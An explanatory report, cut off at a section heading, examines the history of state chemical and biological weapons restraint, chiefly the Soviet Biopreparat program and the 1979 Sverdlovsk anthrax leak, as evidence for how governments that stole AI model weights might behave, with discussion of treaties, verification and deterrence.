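# State Chemical and Biological Weapons Use as Evidence on State Restraint

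## What is state restraint, and why does it matter for stolen AI models?

State restraint means that a government does not build a weapon it could build, or does not use one it could use. The record of restraint with chemical and biological weapons goes back to the First World War. Most governments have promised to do without these weapons, some have broken the promise, and a few have killed large numbers of people with gas. This record now also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because anyone who copies an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If the model could help its user make a weapon, the harm from a theft would depend a good deal on what the thief was willing to do.

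### The assumption

People who write about AI security often take it that a government might spy, compete or even fight with a stolen model, but would not use it for mass killing, whereas a terrorist group might. The reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. A state has territory, leaders and assets that an enemy can strike in return.
2. Its victims, or their allies, can find out who attacked them.
3. Treaties bind it, and most of the world regards the worst weapons as illegitimate.
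4. So a state that could kill on a mass scale will almost always choose not to.
5. A terrorist group has little to lose, may be hard to find and has signed nothing, so others have to keep the capability itself out of its hands.

The premise about retaliation depends on the premise about tracing attacks, because a government that expects to stay anonymous has little reason to fear retaliation. The premise about treaties could hold even if the other two fail, but only if governments keep their promises when cheating would go unnoticed.

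A prominent version of the argument comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes deterrence for the great powers and nonproliferation for everyone else. It argues that a superpower racing for AI dominance should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, at the extreme, by strikes on its datacenters, and that this prospect "constrains the intent of superpowers." Because terrorists are less predictable, the paper proposes limiting what they can do by tracking AI chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into public AI services.

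This assumption shapes their advice on guarding weights. They recommend that developers defend against "well-resourced terrorist organizations and ideological insider threats," but not against the most capable states. They argue that keeping out a top intelligence service could take years of extreme focus and would drive away foreign researchers; at most US AI companies, a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals. They call theft by a rival superpower concerning, but they worry far more about public release of the weights, because terrorists and other hostile non-state actors, who are "far more likely to create ..." could then get them.

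Only one of the two arguments here depends on state restraint. Publishing a model is worse than a single theft because publication is irreversible and gives everyone access, which would be true even if governments were thoroughly reckless. The other argument, that non-state actors are likelier than states to make bioweapons, is a claim about how states behave, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite no historical case for it in that passage. Their threat of sabotage does not support the claim either, because it is meant to deter a bid for AI dominance. Some other punishment would have to deter a government from quietly using a stolen model for weapons work.

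Hendrycks and colleagues do not trust all states. Their "rogue actors" include "small pariah states" as well as terrorist groups, and they write that deterrence requires keeping destabilizing AI in the hands of rational actors. They also put little weight on promises, writing about a proposed moratorium on AI development that "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged." So evidence about Iraq or Syria tests the broad assumption about governments, but it bears less directly on their argument than evidence about the Soviet Union and Russia does.

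A similar division of labor appears in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a set of essays by American and Chinese participants in an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security. Kyle Chan argues that both governments have a shared interest in stopping malicious groups from gaining uplift, meaning help from a model that lets them do more than they could without it. He proposes common safety guidelines, exchanges of information about threats and an emergency hotline. These proposals don't imply that he considers governments safe users; he may focus on non-state misuse because rivals can cooperate on it. Another contributor, Qi Haotian, cautions that the state and non-state domains are connected, because models, data and skilled people move between them.

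The assumption's claim about terrorists is also open to dispute. NSI (2024), a research company, reviewed the scholarship on deterring terrorists and described four models that depart from classic deterrence theory. These include putting pressure on third parties, attacking the legitimacy of a group's cause, and building deterrence cumulatively. If any of these work, terrorists and states differ only in how far they can be deterred.

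Developers' security policies have to set out which thieves to stop first, and that choice depends partly on whether developers assume states are restrained. Security against a criminal gang or a disgruntled employee costs much less than security against a major intelligence service. If states are restrained, a developer can treat theft by a state mainly as a loss of national advantage and concentrate on keeping weights away from terrorists. If they are not, the cheaper security does not protect against some of the thieves best equipped to turn a model's advice into a working weapon.

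### Deterrence, attribution and taboo

Deterrence means preventing an unwanted act by making it seem not worth attempting. *What Deters and Why* (2018), a report from the American policy research organization RAND, distinguishes two methods that governments usually combine. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for example by providing gas masks and vaccines or by tightly securing model weights. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm whoever commits the act. Under the broader definitions the report discusses, that harm can include economic sanctions, diplomatic isolation and loss of standing as well as military force.

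Schaub (2009) puts the logic in terms of expected value. A threat works if it makes defiance worth less to the adversary than compliance. A simple version for a chemical or biological attack looks like this. Let *p* be the chance that the attack succeeds and *B* the benefit if it does. Let *q* be the chance that others identify the attacker and respond, and *C* the cost of that response. Let *V* be what the attacker can expect if it holds back. Deterrence then succeeds when

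*pB − qC < V*.

Denial lowers *p*, and punishment raises *C*. But *C* is multiplied by *q*, so a government that sees a one-in-ten chance of being identified will treat a severe punishment as if it were a tenth as bad. *V* matters too, because a ruler who expects to lose a war or be overthrown may have so little to gain from holding back that threats which would stop a secure government do not stop him. The RAND researchers similarly find in their study of territorial aggression that deterrence fails as often through an aggressor's paranoia and desperation as through opportunism. They also stress that all these quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so a threat he does not believe has no effect, even if the other side means it.

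Attribution, the *q* in the formula, means establishing who carried out an attack or ran a program, well enough to act on it. It can be slow. On the night of 4 February 2018, a helicopter dropped at least one cylinder of chlorine on the Syrian town of Saraqib, affecting at least 12 people. In April 2021, more than three years later, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the helicopter belonged to the Syrian military (Global Issues, *‘Reasonable grounds’ to believe Syrian military helicopter deployed chemical weapon*, 2021). That is a lower standard than a criminal court would need to convict, and someone still has to decide to act on the finding. Secret programs are even harder to attribute, because a weapon in storage has no victims to examine.

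A taboo is a shared belief that using a weapon is wrong in itself, whatever its military value. The governments that signed the Geneva Protocol in 1925 expressed one in its preamble, reproduced in NTI's *1925 Geneva Protocol Text*, describing the use of poison gas in war as "justly condemned by the general opinion of the civilized world." Unlike fear of punishment, a taboo should restrain a government even from attacking people who cannot retaliate. In most cases, though, outsiders can't easily tell the two apart, and a government that sees no use for gas behaves the same way. Scholars of non-use disagree about which explanation matters most. Lying is also ambiguous, because a government that gasses a town and denies it may be acknowledging the taboo or just trying to keep *q* low.

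### The weapons

Nerve agents, such as sarin, VX and the Novichok agents, block an enzyme that the nervous system needs to switch signals off. This overstimulates muscles and glands, and a high dose causes seizures, paralysis and death. Blister agents, of which sulfur mustard is the best known, burn the skin, eyes and airways and often blind their victims. They injure far more people than they kill, according to OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, so death counts alone understate the harm they do. Chlorine is a choking agent, which makes the lungs fill with fluid.

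Anthrax is a disease usually caused by a bacterium that lives in soil around the world and mostly infects grazing animals. People can take in its hardy spores through a cut, in food or by breathing, and the inhaled form is the deadliest, according to *About Anthrax* from the CDC, the US public health agency. Antibiotics can treat the disease. It is not known to pass from person to person, according to the Utah Department of Health and Human Services' *Anthrax*, so an anthrax release harms the people its spores reach but does not start an epidemic. A contagious agent could spread further, and a government could not count on keeping it away from its own people.

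### What the treaties forbid, and who checks

Three treaties cover these weapons, and they differ a great deal in how much they ask and in whether anyone can verify compliance.

The Geneva Protocol, in force since 1928, bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their development, production or stockpiling. *Geneva Protocol*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), adds that the text implicitly excludes internal and civil conflicts and contains no means of verification. Many governments joined with a reservation that they would no longer consider themselves bound if an enemy used such weapons first, so in practice the protocol became a promise not to use them first. NTI lists Iraq, Syria, China and the United States among the countries that still hold reservations.

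The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, goes much further. Its 189 parties have agreed never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they hold or convert them to peaceful use. Protective research remains legal, so a government could disguise a secret weapons program as defensive work. The convention has no inspectorate. A government that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations under Article V or request a UN Security Council investigation under Article VI, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs guide *Biological Weapons Convention*. Any of the council's five permanent members can veto such an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

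Governments spent years trying to close this gap by negotiating a legally binding protocol to strengthen the convention, but the talks halted in 2001. A working group took up compliance and verification again after a 2022 review conference, but it decides by consensus, and Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). When the group met for its last scheduled session on 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told it that the convention still provides no way to verify compliance, as reported in The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Guterres also credited the treaty with helping to prevent catastrophe for more than fifty years. CBW Events says the treaty played a major part in keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as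 many commentators had feared. This is evidence for restraint, but without inspections nobody can be sure how much of the apparent compliance is real.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has the strongest checks. Its parties undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy existing stocks and the plants that made them, according to *Fundamental Provisions* from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon if someone intends it as one, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains that governments declare what they have, and that OPCW inspectors regularly visit the declared military and industrial sites to check and also investigate alleged use. Any party may also request a challenge inspection anywhere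 on another party's territory, including at undeclared sites. The system still relies heavily on honest declarations, because routine inspections cover only the sites that governments declare.

Outside the three treaties, the UN Secretary-General can investigate alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. The General Assembly set up this power in 1987 and the Security Council reaffirmed it in 1988. Any UN member state can report an allegation, and the Secretary-General may then send a team of experts to the site. The mechanism has no permanent staff and relies on a roster of specialists and laboratories nominated by governments. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, the OPCW now handles chemical cases involving CWC parties, and the Secretary-General's mechanism is the only international means of investigating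 alleged biological attacks. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists investigations in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, all of which concerned chemical weapons. The power covers only alleged use, so the Secretary-General cannot use it to investigate a government that builds and stores biological weapons without using them.

### Four questions for every case

"Was the state restrained?" is too blunt a question to put to this history, because a government can be restrained in one respect and reckless in another. It helps to ask four narrower ones:

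- Did the state build what it had renounced?
- Did it keep the material contained?
- Did it use the weapon on a small scale?
- Did it use the weapon for mass killing, meaning an attack that killed hundreds of people or more?

Secretly building weapons is evidence against relying on treaties. It is much weaker evidence about use, since a government may want a weapon to deter an enemy, to retaliate or as a last resort, and may never order an attack. The date also matters, because before the CWC took effect, a government could stockpile nerve agents without breaking any of these three treaties.

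Containment has little to do with restraint. A leak can kill people when no official wished to harm anyone, so it is evidence of carelessness but little evidence of intent. Still, the case for worrying less about states that steal AI models assumes, without saying so, that they can contain what they hold. A government that would never deliberately release a pathogen is still dangerous if it cannot keep one from escaping.

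Small-scale use, such as the poisoning of a single exile, shows that neither the taboo nor the fear of exposure was strong enough to prevent it. The same government may still consider mass killing far too dangerous, because a death it can deny leads to expelled diplomats and sanctions, while a massacre might lead to war. Treating an assassination as a step toward mass murder assumes that the government fears the same consequences in both cases.

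What a mass killing shows about a government's restraint depends on who the victims were and what they or their allies could do in return. A government that gasses people who cannot retaliate has shown that the taboo does not restrain it, but an enemy with a powerful air force may still be able to deter it. A record free of mass killing is also ambiguous. It may reflect restraint, or the government may never have had both a usable weapon and a reason to use it.

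## Why did the Soviet Union expand its biological weapons program after signing the ban?

The Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its offensive biological weapons program at the end of 1971, a few months before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. For most of the next two decades it built up the program, the largest any country has run, while telling other governments that it had no such weapons. The military archives are still closed, so most of what outsiders know comes from scientists in the program's civilian branch. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, two arms-control scholars in the United States, interviewed about a dozen former Soviet weapons scientists for a 900-page history published in 2012. They still could not settle why the Soviet Union wanted the weapons or whom it meant to attack, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The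 History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review of the book.

### From 1928 to the treaty

In the wars Russia fought between 1904 and 1921, disease caused more casualties than weapons did. In 1928 the Soviet military leadership secretly ordered work on biological weapons and defenses against them, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg's 2014 testimony to the US Congress, points out that Germany was not an enemy at the time and that no other country had such a program. So the Soviet Union was not catching up with a rival when it started.

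Ten years later the defense commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, said in a speech that the Soviet Union still adhered to the Geneva Protocol but was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs against anyone who used them first. His colleagues in the Kremlin thought the speech a gross indiscretion, because they wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

By the late 1960s, most of the top Soviet military leadership thought nuclear weapons had made the biological weapons program unnecessary. Soviet biology had also not recovered from the influence of Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics and whose views Stalin and Khrushchev had made state policy. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist in the program, recalled that the high command considered closing it.

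In November 1969, the United States unexpectedly gave up its own biological weapons. Britain proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone, with a research ban and on-site inspections. Moscow opposed the idea until 1971, then negotiated the final text with Washington. The two governments removed the research ban and the inspections, so the United States shares responsibility for a treaty that nobody could verify. When the Soviet Union ratified it in February 1975, it declared that it possessed no biological weapons. The treaty took effect the next month, making the Soviet offensive program illegal.

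### Biopreparat

To hide such a large program, the government created Biopreparat, nominally a civilian pharmaceutical organization, which secretly answered to the 15th Directorate of the military's General Staff. Slides on the 2012 history from the University of Maryland (2013) describe how Biopreparat's institutes hid their purpose even from their own staff. The first cover story was that an institute did civilian research, which was true of about 15 percent of the work. Employees with more access were told that the institute was working on defenses against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the work was offensive, though Domaradskij thought any adult would have guessed. At Vector, the virus institute in Siberia, 30 of the 4,200 employees had that clearance.

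Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities under Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of the facilities were standby plants that could together begin producing thousands of tons of agent within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. By 1990 the military had tested 13 agents and had delivery systems for them. The stockpiles held only older strains that had not been genetically modified, because the new generation was not ready until the Soviet Union was already breaking up.

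Kenneth Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, estimated the program's workforce at about 70,000, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, a 1999 article by the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker. That total included some 40,000 people in Biopreparat, 15,000 under the defense ministry and 10,000 under the agriculture ministry. Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, another review of the 2012 history, gives 65,000, the sum of Alibek's figures for the three largest employers, so the two estimates differ less than they seem to. Only about 9,000 of Biopreparat's people were scientists or engineers.

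The program sometimes lost control of its pathogens. Zilinskas writes that in the early 1970s smallpox virus escaped from an open-air test in the Aral Sea, infected a scientist on a research ship and started a small but deadly outbreak. In 1984, according to Domaradskij's memoir, a scientist moving from a military laboratory to Biopreparat stole a bacterial strain for his doctorate, and senior officials reportedly covered up the theft.

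### Four explanations for the expansion

Much of the pressure for a new program came from scientists who cared little about weapons. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist in his thirties and one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, saw Western laboratories moving toward genetic engineering while his own country fell behind. According to Vladimir Pasechnik, the program's first major defector, Ovchinnikov wrote to the party's Central Committee in 1970 or early 1971 that applying the new biology to weapons was vital to national defense. Pasechnik had heard about the memorandum from friends and never read it. In a remark that may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, but "offer one weapon and you'll get full support." He did get the support, and a 1974 decree extended it to civilian medicine, farming and industry.

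Ovchinnikov also needed a general's support. Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor, had run biological warfare for the General Staff since the 1950s, but some of his colleagues thought the work was useless. Zilinskas argues that Smirnov won them over by raising the prospect of American genetic weapons. Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, hated thinking about military questions and left them to the defense ministry, so hardly anyone with the power to stop the program had a reason to. Nearly all the accounts of these events come from scientists, who may well exaggerate scientists' role. Zilinskas thinks the General Staff made the final decision.

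A second explanation is that Soviet officials believed the Americans were cheating. The United States did have a biological weapons program in August 1967, when a secret Soviet decree called for preparations to match it. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former US weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers, and he complained that the visit was superficial. KGB officers told scientists in the secret institutes that the United States was still making biological weapons, but they never offered any evidence. Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known that the American program had ended, but they may not have told the decision-makers, and military intelligence routinely exaggerated American threats to win money for weapons.

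A less charitable reading is that Soviet leaders saw an opportunity. The Americans had just given up their biological weapons and the treaty had no inspectors, so a secret program offered an advantage that no enemy could prepare for. The University of Maryland slides cite Arkady Shevchenko, a senior Soviet diplomat who defected, for this view and describe the policy as "pure cynical deception." Zilinskas lists the high chance of keeping the program secret among six factors behind the decision. But because enemies did not know about the arsenal, it could not deter them, which Voroshilov had tried to do with his speech in 1938.

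Finally, the General Staff may have had specific military uses in mind, though the evidence is thin. The scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed were not cleared to see war plans and were repeating what military colleagues had told them. In the most extreme scenario, the Soviet Union would use biological weapons after a nuclear exchange to kill the surviving Americans. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (Bangor Daily News, 2012) reported this as the Soviet plan for all-out war. Other scenarios involved attacks on bases and ports behind NATO's front line, or on China, whose enormous army worried Soviet planners after the border fighting of 1969.

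The delivery systems fit the last two scenarios much better than the first. Leitenberg found that the aircraft assigned to deliver the weapons could reach Alaska but not the rest of the continental United States. He also found no evidence for the biological missile warhead that others have described. He concludes that the targets would have been Europe and China.

These explanations are compatible, but some explain more than others. Fear of the United States and China could explain some kind of program at almost any time in the 1960s, yet the existing one was languishing then. What changed around 1971 was that Ovchinnikov had a new technology to promote and Smirnov had a reason to back it. The treaty did not stop them because nobody expected it to expose them.

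### The dispute over American disinformation

American agencies may have made the suspicion worse. From about 1965, the FBI and the US Army ran a deception campaign to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological research. After the 1969 renunciation, they used a double agent to falsely tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive program. The CIA and the National Security Council learned of this only in early 1971, and the campaign stopped by mid-1971. The Soviet leadership approved the expansion a few months later, so the campaign came early enough to have influenced the decision.

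Scholars have since argued about the US deception campaign. Garthoff (2000), in the article *Polyakov's Run*, raised the question of whether US intelligence had been "a little too clever." In their 2012 history, Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the campaign "a horrendous mistake" and thought it may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the United States had never stopped its own biological weapons program. In testimony to Congress in 2014, Leitenberg still called the campaign incomprehensibly foolish but concluded that it "did not affect" the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

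He had three reasons. The American messages do not appear in the Central Committee documents that researchers obtained in 2006. None of the former officials and scientists he interviewed thought the messages had mattered. Soviet intelligence never found a place where the supposed American program could be operating.

None of this is conclusive. The documents date from 1986 to 1992, at least fourteen years after the decision, so it means little that they don't mention the deception. In such a secretive system, very few people would have heard about a tip from a double agent, and the scientists were probably not among them. If the leaders decided in 1971, the failure to find an American program may have come too late to matter. Leitenberg is probably right that the expansion would have gone ahead anyway, since its main sponsors had other reasons to want it. But we can't rule out that the deception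 helped them make their case.

### How the secret came out, and why protest failed

Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union had an offensive program. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979, the Carter and Reagan administrations sent Moscow six or seven formal protests, and the Soviet foreign ministry replied that they were harming the treaty and destroying détente. *Soviet Biological Warfare Threat*, a 1986 booklet from the US Defense Intelligence Agency, treated the program's existence as settled.

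Moscow had also begun to worry about exposure. In November 1986 the Politburo discussed destroying the stockpiles because negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty that might bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants. The defense ministry and Biopreparat obtained repeated delays, and advanced research continued. The prospect of inspections thus led Soviet leaders to consider destroying the stockpiles, which the existing treaty had not done, but they planned to remove only the most incriminating evidence and keep the rest.

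In October 1989 Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and told the British about the program. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, published Kremlin papers on what followed. In January 1990 the foreign ministry suggested sharing a little information about Sverdlovsk with the Americans. The defense minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that any exchange would contradict years of Soviet claims that the country had never had biological weapons. The next day Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, withdrew the wording and called it "unfortunate."

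On 14 May the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw the arms industry for the Politburo, sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a selective and partly false account of the program. Alibek, who was still at Biopreparat, took a draft of the official reply to Karpov. Karpov said he knew what Alibek did, and that "none of what is written here is true."

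American and British leaders, ministers and ambassadors raised the matter as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Three days after the protest, Secretary of State James Baker handed a paper to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze, as they drove to Zagorsk, a monastery town near one of the military's biological institutes. Shevardnadze said he didn't think it could be so. His talking points for their August meeting, headed *Biological weapons*, included the denial "We have no biological weapons" and an offer to let Americans visit any site they had named. Western experts visited in January 1991 and left more suspicious than when they arrived.

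Gorbachev denied the program too. According to the University of Maryland slides, he first told Western leaders that he would find out, then that the Soviet Union had no such weapons, and added that he had heard the Americans did. Leitenberg thinks the Politburo papers prove beyond doubt that Gorbachev knew the truth, but Hoffman finds Gorbachev's role before May 1990 unclear. Even if Hoffman is right, Gorbachev knew at least the outline of the program when he denied it after Zaikov's letter.

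Gorbachev's weakness at home explains much of his conduct. In these months the Baltic republics were trying to leave, the cities were short of food, and he was relying on the army and the KGB, which supplied his information and lied to him. But Western governments also made denial easy by trying to settle the matter quietly, partly to avoid weakening Gorbachev, whom they needed for German reunification and arms control. By 1990 the chance that others would identify the violation, *q* in the deterrence formula, was close to one, but the penalty, *C*, was a series of private complaints.

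### Yeltsin and the Trilateral Statement

Boris Yeltsin, who took over in Moscow when the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991, was more candid. Under American pressure, he publicly admitted that an offensive program had continued until March 1992. In April he ordered it closed. He promised to dismiss the officials who had run it, some of whom had advised him to keep it going, but never did. After further defections, the United States and Britain complained that work was still under way.

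In September 1992 Russia, the United States and Britain signed the Trilateral Statement, in which Russia promised the other two access to its military biological facilities. Some visits took place over the next two years, but Russia never opened the military laboratories. Russian negotiators insisted on first agreeing on definitions and detailed rules for visits, and they demanded access to American military medical laboratories overseas in return. Whenever the foreign ministry made concessions, the defense ministry and the arms industry's overseers reversed them. The talks ended in 1996.

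Zilinskas portrays Yeltsin as trying to shut the program down while his own military undermined him. Leitenberg thinks Yeltsin didn't care. On either view, an order from the head of state was not enough to open the laboratories. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to restrain a government by persuading or threatening its leader.

Foreign aid did more than signed agreements to curb the civilian half of the program. American and European donors paid Biopreparat and agriculture ministry institutes to convert to peaceful research, and went inside the institutes to check. Russia has since returned to its earlier official position that the Soviet Union only ever did defensive research.

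### The laboratories that stayed closed

Three military institutes, at Kirov, Yekaterinburg (formerly Sverdlovsk) and Sergiyev Posad (formerly Zagorsk), never opened to foreign inspectors. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported, based on satellite images, that ten new buildings were under construction at Sergiyev Posad. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organization, noted that construction apparently began in the months after Russia failed to take Kyiv in 2022, and that its exact purpose was unclear. NTI's *Risky Business* described the images as consistent with a laboratory for highly dangerous germs.

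The US government has drawn a firmer conclusion. According to a Washington Post report reprinted by The Geopost, the State Department assessed in April 2024 that Russia maintains an offensive program, and cited the modernization of the military's 48th Central Scientific Research Institute, which includes the site. The institute is also under US sanctions, according to the Treasury Department's *Sanctions List Search*. The head of the site says it is part of Russia's biological defense system.

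In August 2026 a spokesman for HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, said that a new laboratory on isolated Lisiy Island may be doing weapons-related research, as reported in The New Voice of Ukraine's *HUR* (2026). Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in making this charge. RFE/RL's *A Secluded Russian Island May Hold Bioweapons Secrets*, published that September, gave some support for part of it by linking the facility to an institute already accused of developing biological weapons for the military. The Russian-language version, *Биологи в военной форме* ("Biologists in Uniform"), reported that the center was built between 2021 and 2025 and that a military man runs it. These are signs of military involvement and secrecy, but a purely defensive laboratory could show both, and outsiders without access have no good way to tell which kind this is.

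### An arsenal without a war

The Soviet case is strong evidence that signing a treaty does not necessarily stop a government from building weapons. The Soviet government helped write the ban, signed it and then broke it on an enormous scale for as long as the country existed. Yet nobody has shown that it ever used the weapons for mass killing. The best-known allegation, that the Red Army spread tularemia at Stalingrad in 1942, is spurious according to the University of Maryland slides.

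The Soviet Union never used these weapons largely because the occasion never arose. Every scenario that Leitenberg and Zilinskas heard about began with a major war against NATO or China, and the standby plants would have been ordered to start production only if such a war seemed near. That order never came. Deterrence was part of the reason, because fear of nuclear weapons helped keep the Soviet Union and its enemies from fighting. But this doesn't show that fear of retaliation would also have kept the biological weapons in storage once a war had begun, and the planners seem to have assumed that in some wars it would not.

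The military's uncertainty about how it would use the weapons may also have mattered. Leitenberg and Zilinskas found no document explaining when commanders would use them or against whom. The slides raise the possibility of an acquisition program "run amok," with vast research and production capacity but weak means of delivery. If so, the apparent restraint was partly confusion. The same slides argue, though, that the standby plants imply an intention to use the weapons, and that after 1971 this could not have meant retaliation in kind because the United States had no biological weapons left. The point about retaliation holds only if Soviet leaders knew the American weapons were gone. If they believed their own intelligence briefings, they may have seen their arsenal as an answer to an American one.

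Afghanistan is the closest thing to a test of the taboo against biological weapons, because the Soviet army fought there for nine years against guerrillas who could not have retaliated in kind. The Reagan administration accused Moscow of using fungal toxins in Asian wars, but Leitenberg and Zilinskas found that the Soviet program had never produced them. Soviet restraint in Afghanistan is still weak evidence of moral inhibition, because the program designed its biological weapons for attacking bases, ports and whole populations, not for the battlefield. They were of little use against small bands of fighters in the mountains.

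## What happened at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and how was it proved?

On Monday 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military microbiology institute in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and drifted south on the wind. At least 66 people died. The leak was the most visible sign of the secret program that the Soviet leadership had been expanding since 1971, but outsiders disagreed for more than a decade about whether the leak had happened.

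The fullest account is *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994). Matthew Meselson, the Harvard biologist who led the team, had earlier thought the Soviet government's explanation, that contaminated meat caused the outbreak, was quite believable.

### The outbreak and the cover-up

The first people fell ill on 4 April. Patients who died did so, on average, three days after their first symptoms. By the time laboratory tests identified anthrax on 11 April, at least 14 people had died. New cases kept appearing until 15 May. Health workers gave antibiotics to patients' households, and about 80 percent of the 59,000 people eligible for vaccination received at least one dose. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees in the worst-hit district, and police shot stray dogs. Newspapers and posters warned against uninspected meat.

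According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, the military told nobody about the release, not even the local health authorities, who might have saved more lives if they had known. Victims most often fell ill nine or ten days after the release, so a warning on the first day would have left time to give antibiotics to everyone who had been downwind.

KGB officers confiscated the hospital and public health records. According to a 2021 New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, they also made Raisa Smirnova, a factory worker who survived, sign a promise to say nothing for 25 years. Viktor Romanenko, then a public health researcher in the city, said he knew at once from the pattern and timing of the cases that the source was a single airborne release. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat because, he recalled, "the task was to defend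 the honor of the country."

Moscow may not have ordered the lie. In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson guessed that it began inside Compound 19, with a commander who did not want to tell his superiors that he had just killed many Soviet citizens.

It is also uncertain why the spores escaped. The usual explanation is that maintenance staff failed to replace a filter on a vent. A retired counterintelligence officer gave a Russian journalist a similar account, citing tapped telephone calls at the laboratory. These accounts are secondhand, and Meselson says he does not know whether the filter story is true, but none of them suggests that the release was deliberate.

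Fear of retaliation could not have prevented these deaths, because nobody decided to cause them. They resulted from a failure to contain the spores, which secrecy then made deadlier. Soviet planners had built the program for a war against foreign enemies, but it killed people who lived and worked nearby. The toll could have been much worse, since Compound 19 was in the southern part of a city of 1.2 million people and the north wind that day carried the spores away from the center.

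### A dispute over circumstantial evidence

News of the outbreak reached the West in October 1979 through a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. By early 1980 the story had grown to include an explosion at a secret installation and about a thousand deaths. The declassified papers collected in Wampler and Blanton's *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001) show how American analysts responded. At first the CIA thought the evidence insufficient. Analysts then reviewed satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19, and a visit to the city by the defense minister. In a memorandum from about 1980, the CIA called the evidence for a weapons accident "compelling," though circumstantial.

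The analysts correctly identified the source but were wrong about much else. The same memorandum relied partly on the belief that soldiers had handled the response almost alone, but Meselson and colleagues later found that the military took little or no part in the public health work. Some American estimates of the death toll were also far too high.

The Soviet government replied in March 1980 that people had caught intestinal anthrax from the meat of sick animals, sold illegally by private owners. Soviet physicians gave a fuller version on a tour of the United States in April 1988. They blamed a 29-ton batch of badly sterilized bone meal, sold as animal feed from 25 March 1979. They said the feed had infected livestock south of the city, and that meat from these animals had then infected 96 people, of whom 64 died. According to the physicians, almost no children fell ill because they ate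 their main meals at schools that served only inspected meat.

Several American scientists believed the Soviet account. The Nobel-winning biologist Joshua Lederberg wrote in 1986, after a trip to Moscow, that it was "very likely to be true." In September 1988, Meselson described it as "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, and called for a review of the American version. He told a Senate hearing the next year that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. Meselson now says that he was only reporting what the Russians had told him and should have made that clearer. His article did more than report their account, although he also kept asking Moscow to let him investigate at the site.

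The doubters had a serious argument, because medical references at the time gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of about a week or less, but people in Sverdlovsk had kept falling ill for six weeks. A cloud of spores passes in hours, whereas contaminated meat stored in a refrigerator could infect people weeks later. The American analysts saw the same problem and supposed that spores had killed the first victims and meat from contaminated cattle the later ones. Both sides were wrong about the incubation period. Experiments on monkeys, some of them from the 1950s, had shown that spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before causing illness, but hardly anyone in the dispute remembered these experiments.

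Donald Ellis, an American physicist who lived in Sverdlovsk with his family during part of the outbreak, noticed nothing unusual. This seemed to be evidence against a disaster, but in hindsight it shows how little a foreigner could see in a closed society.

### Yeltsin's admission

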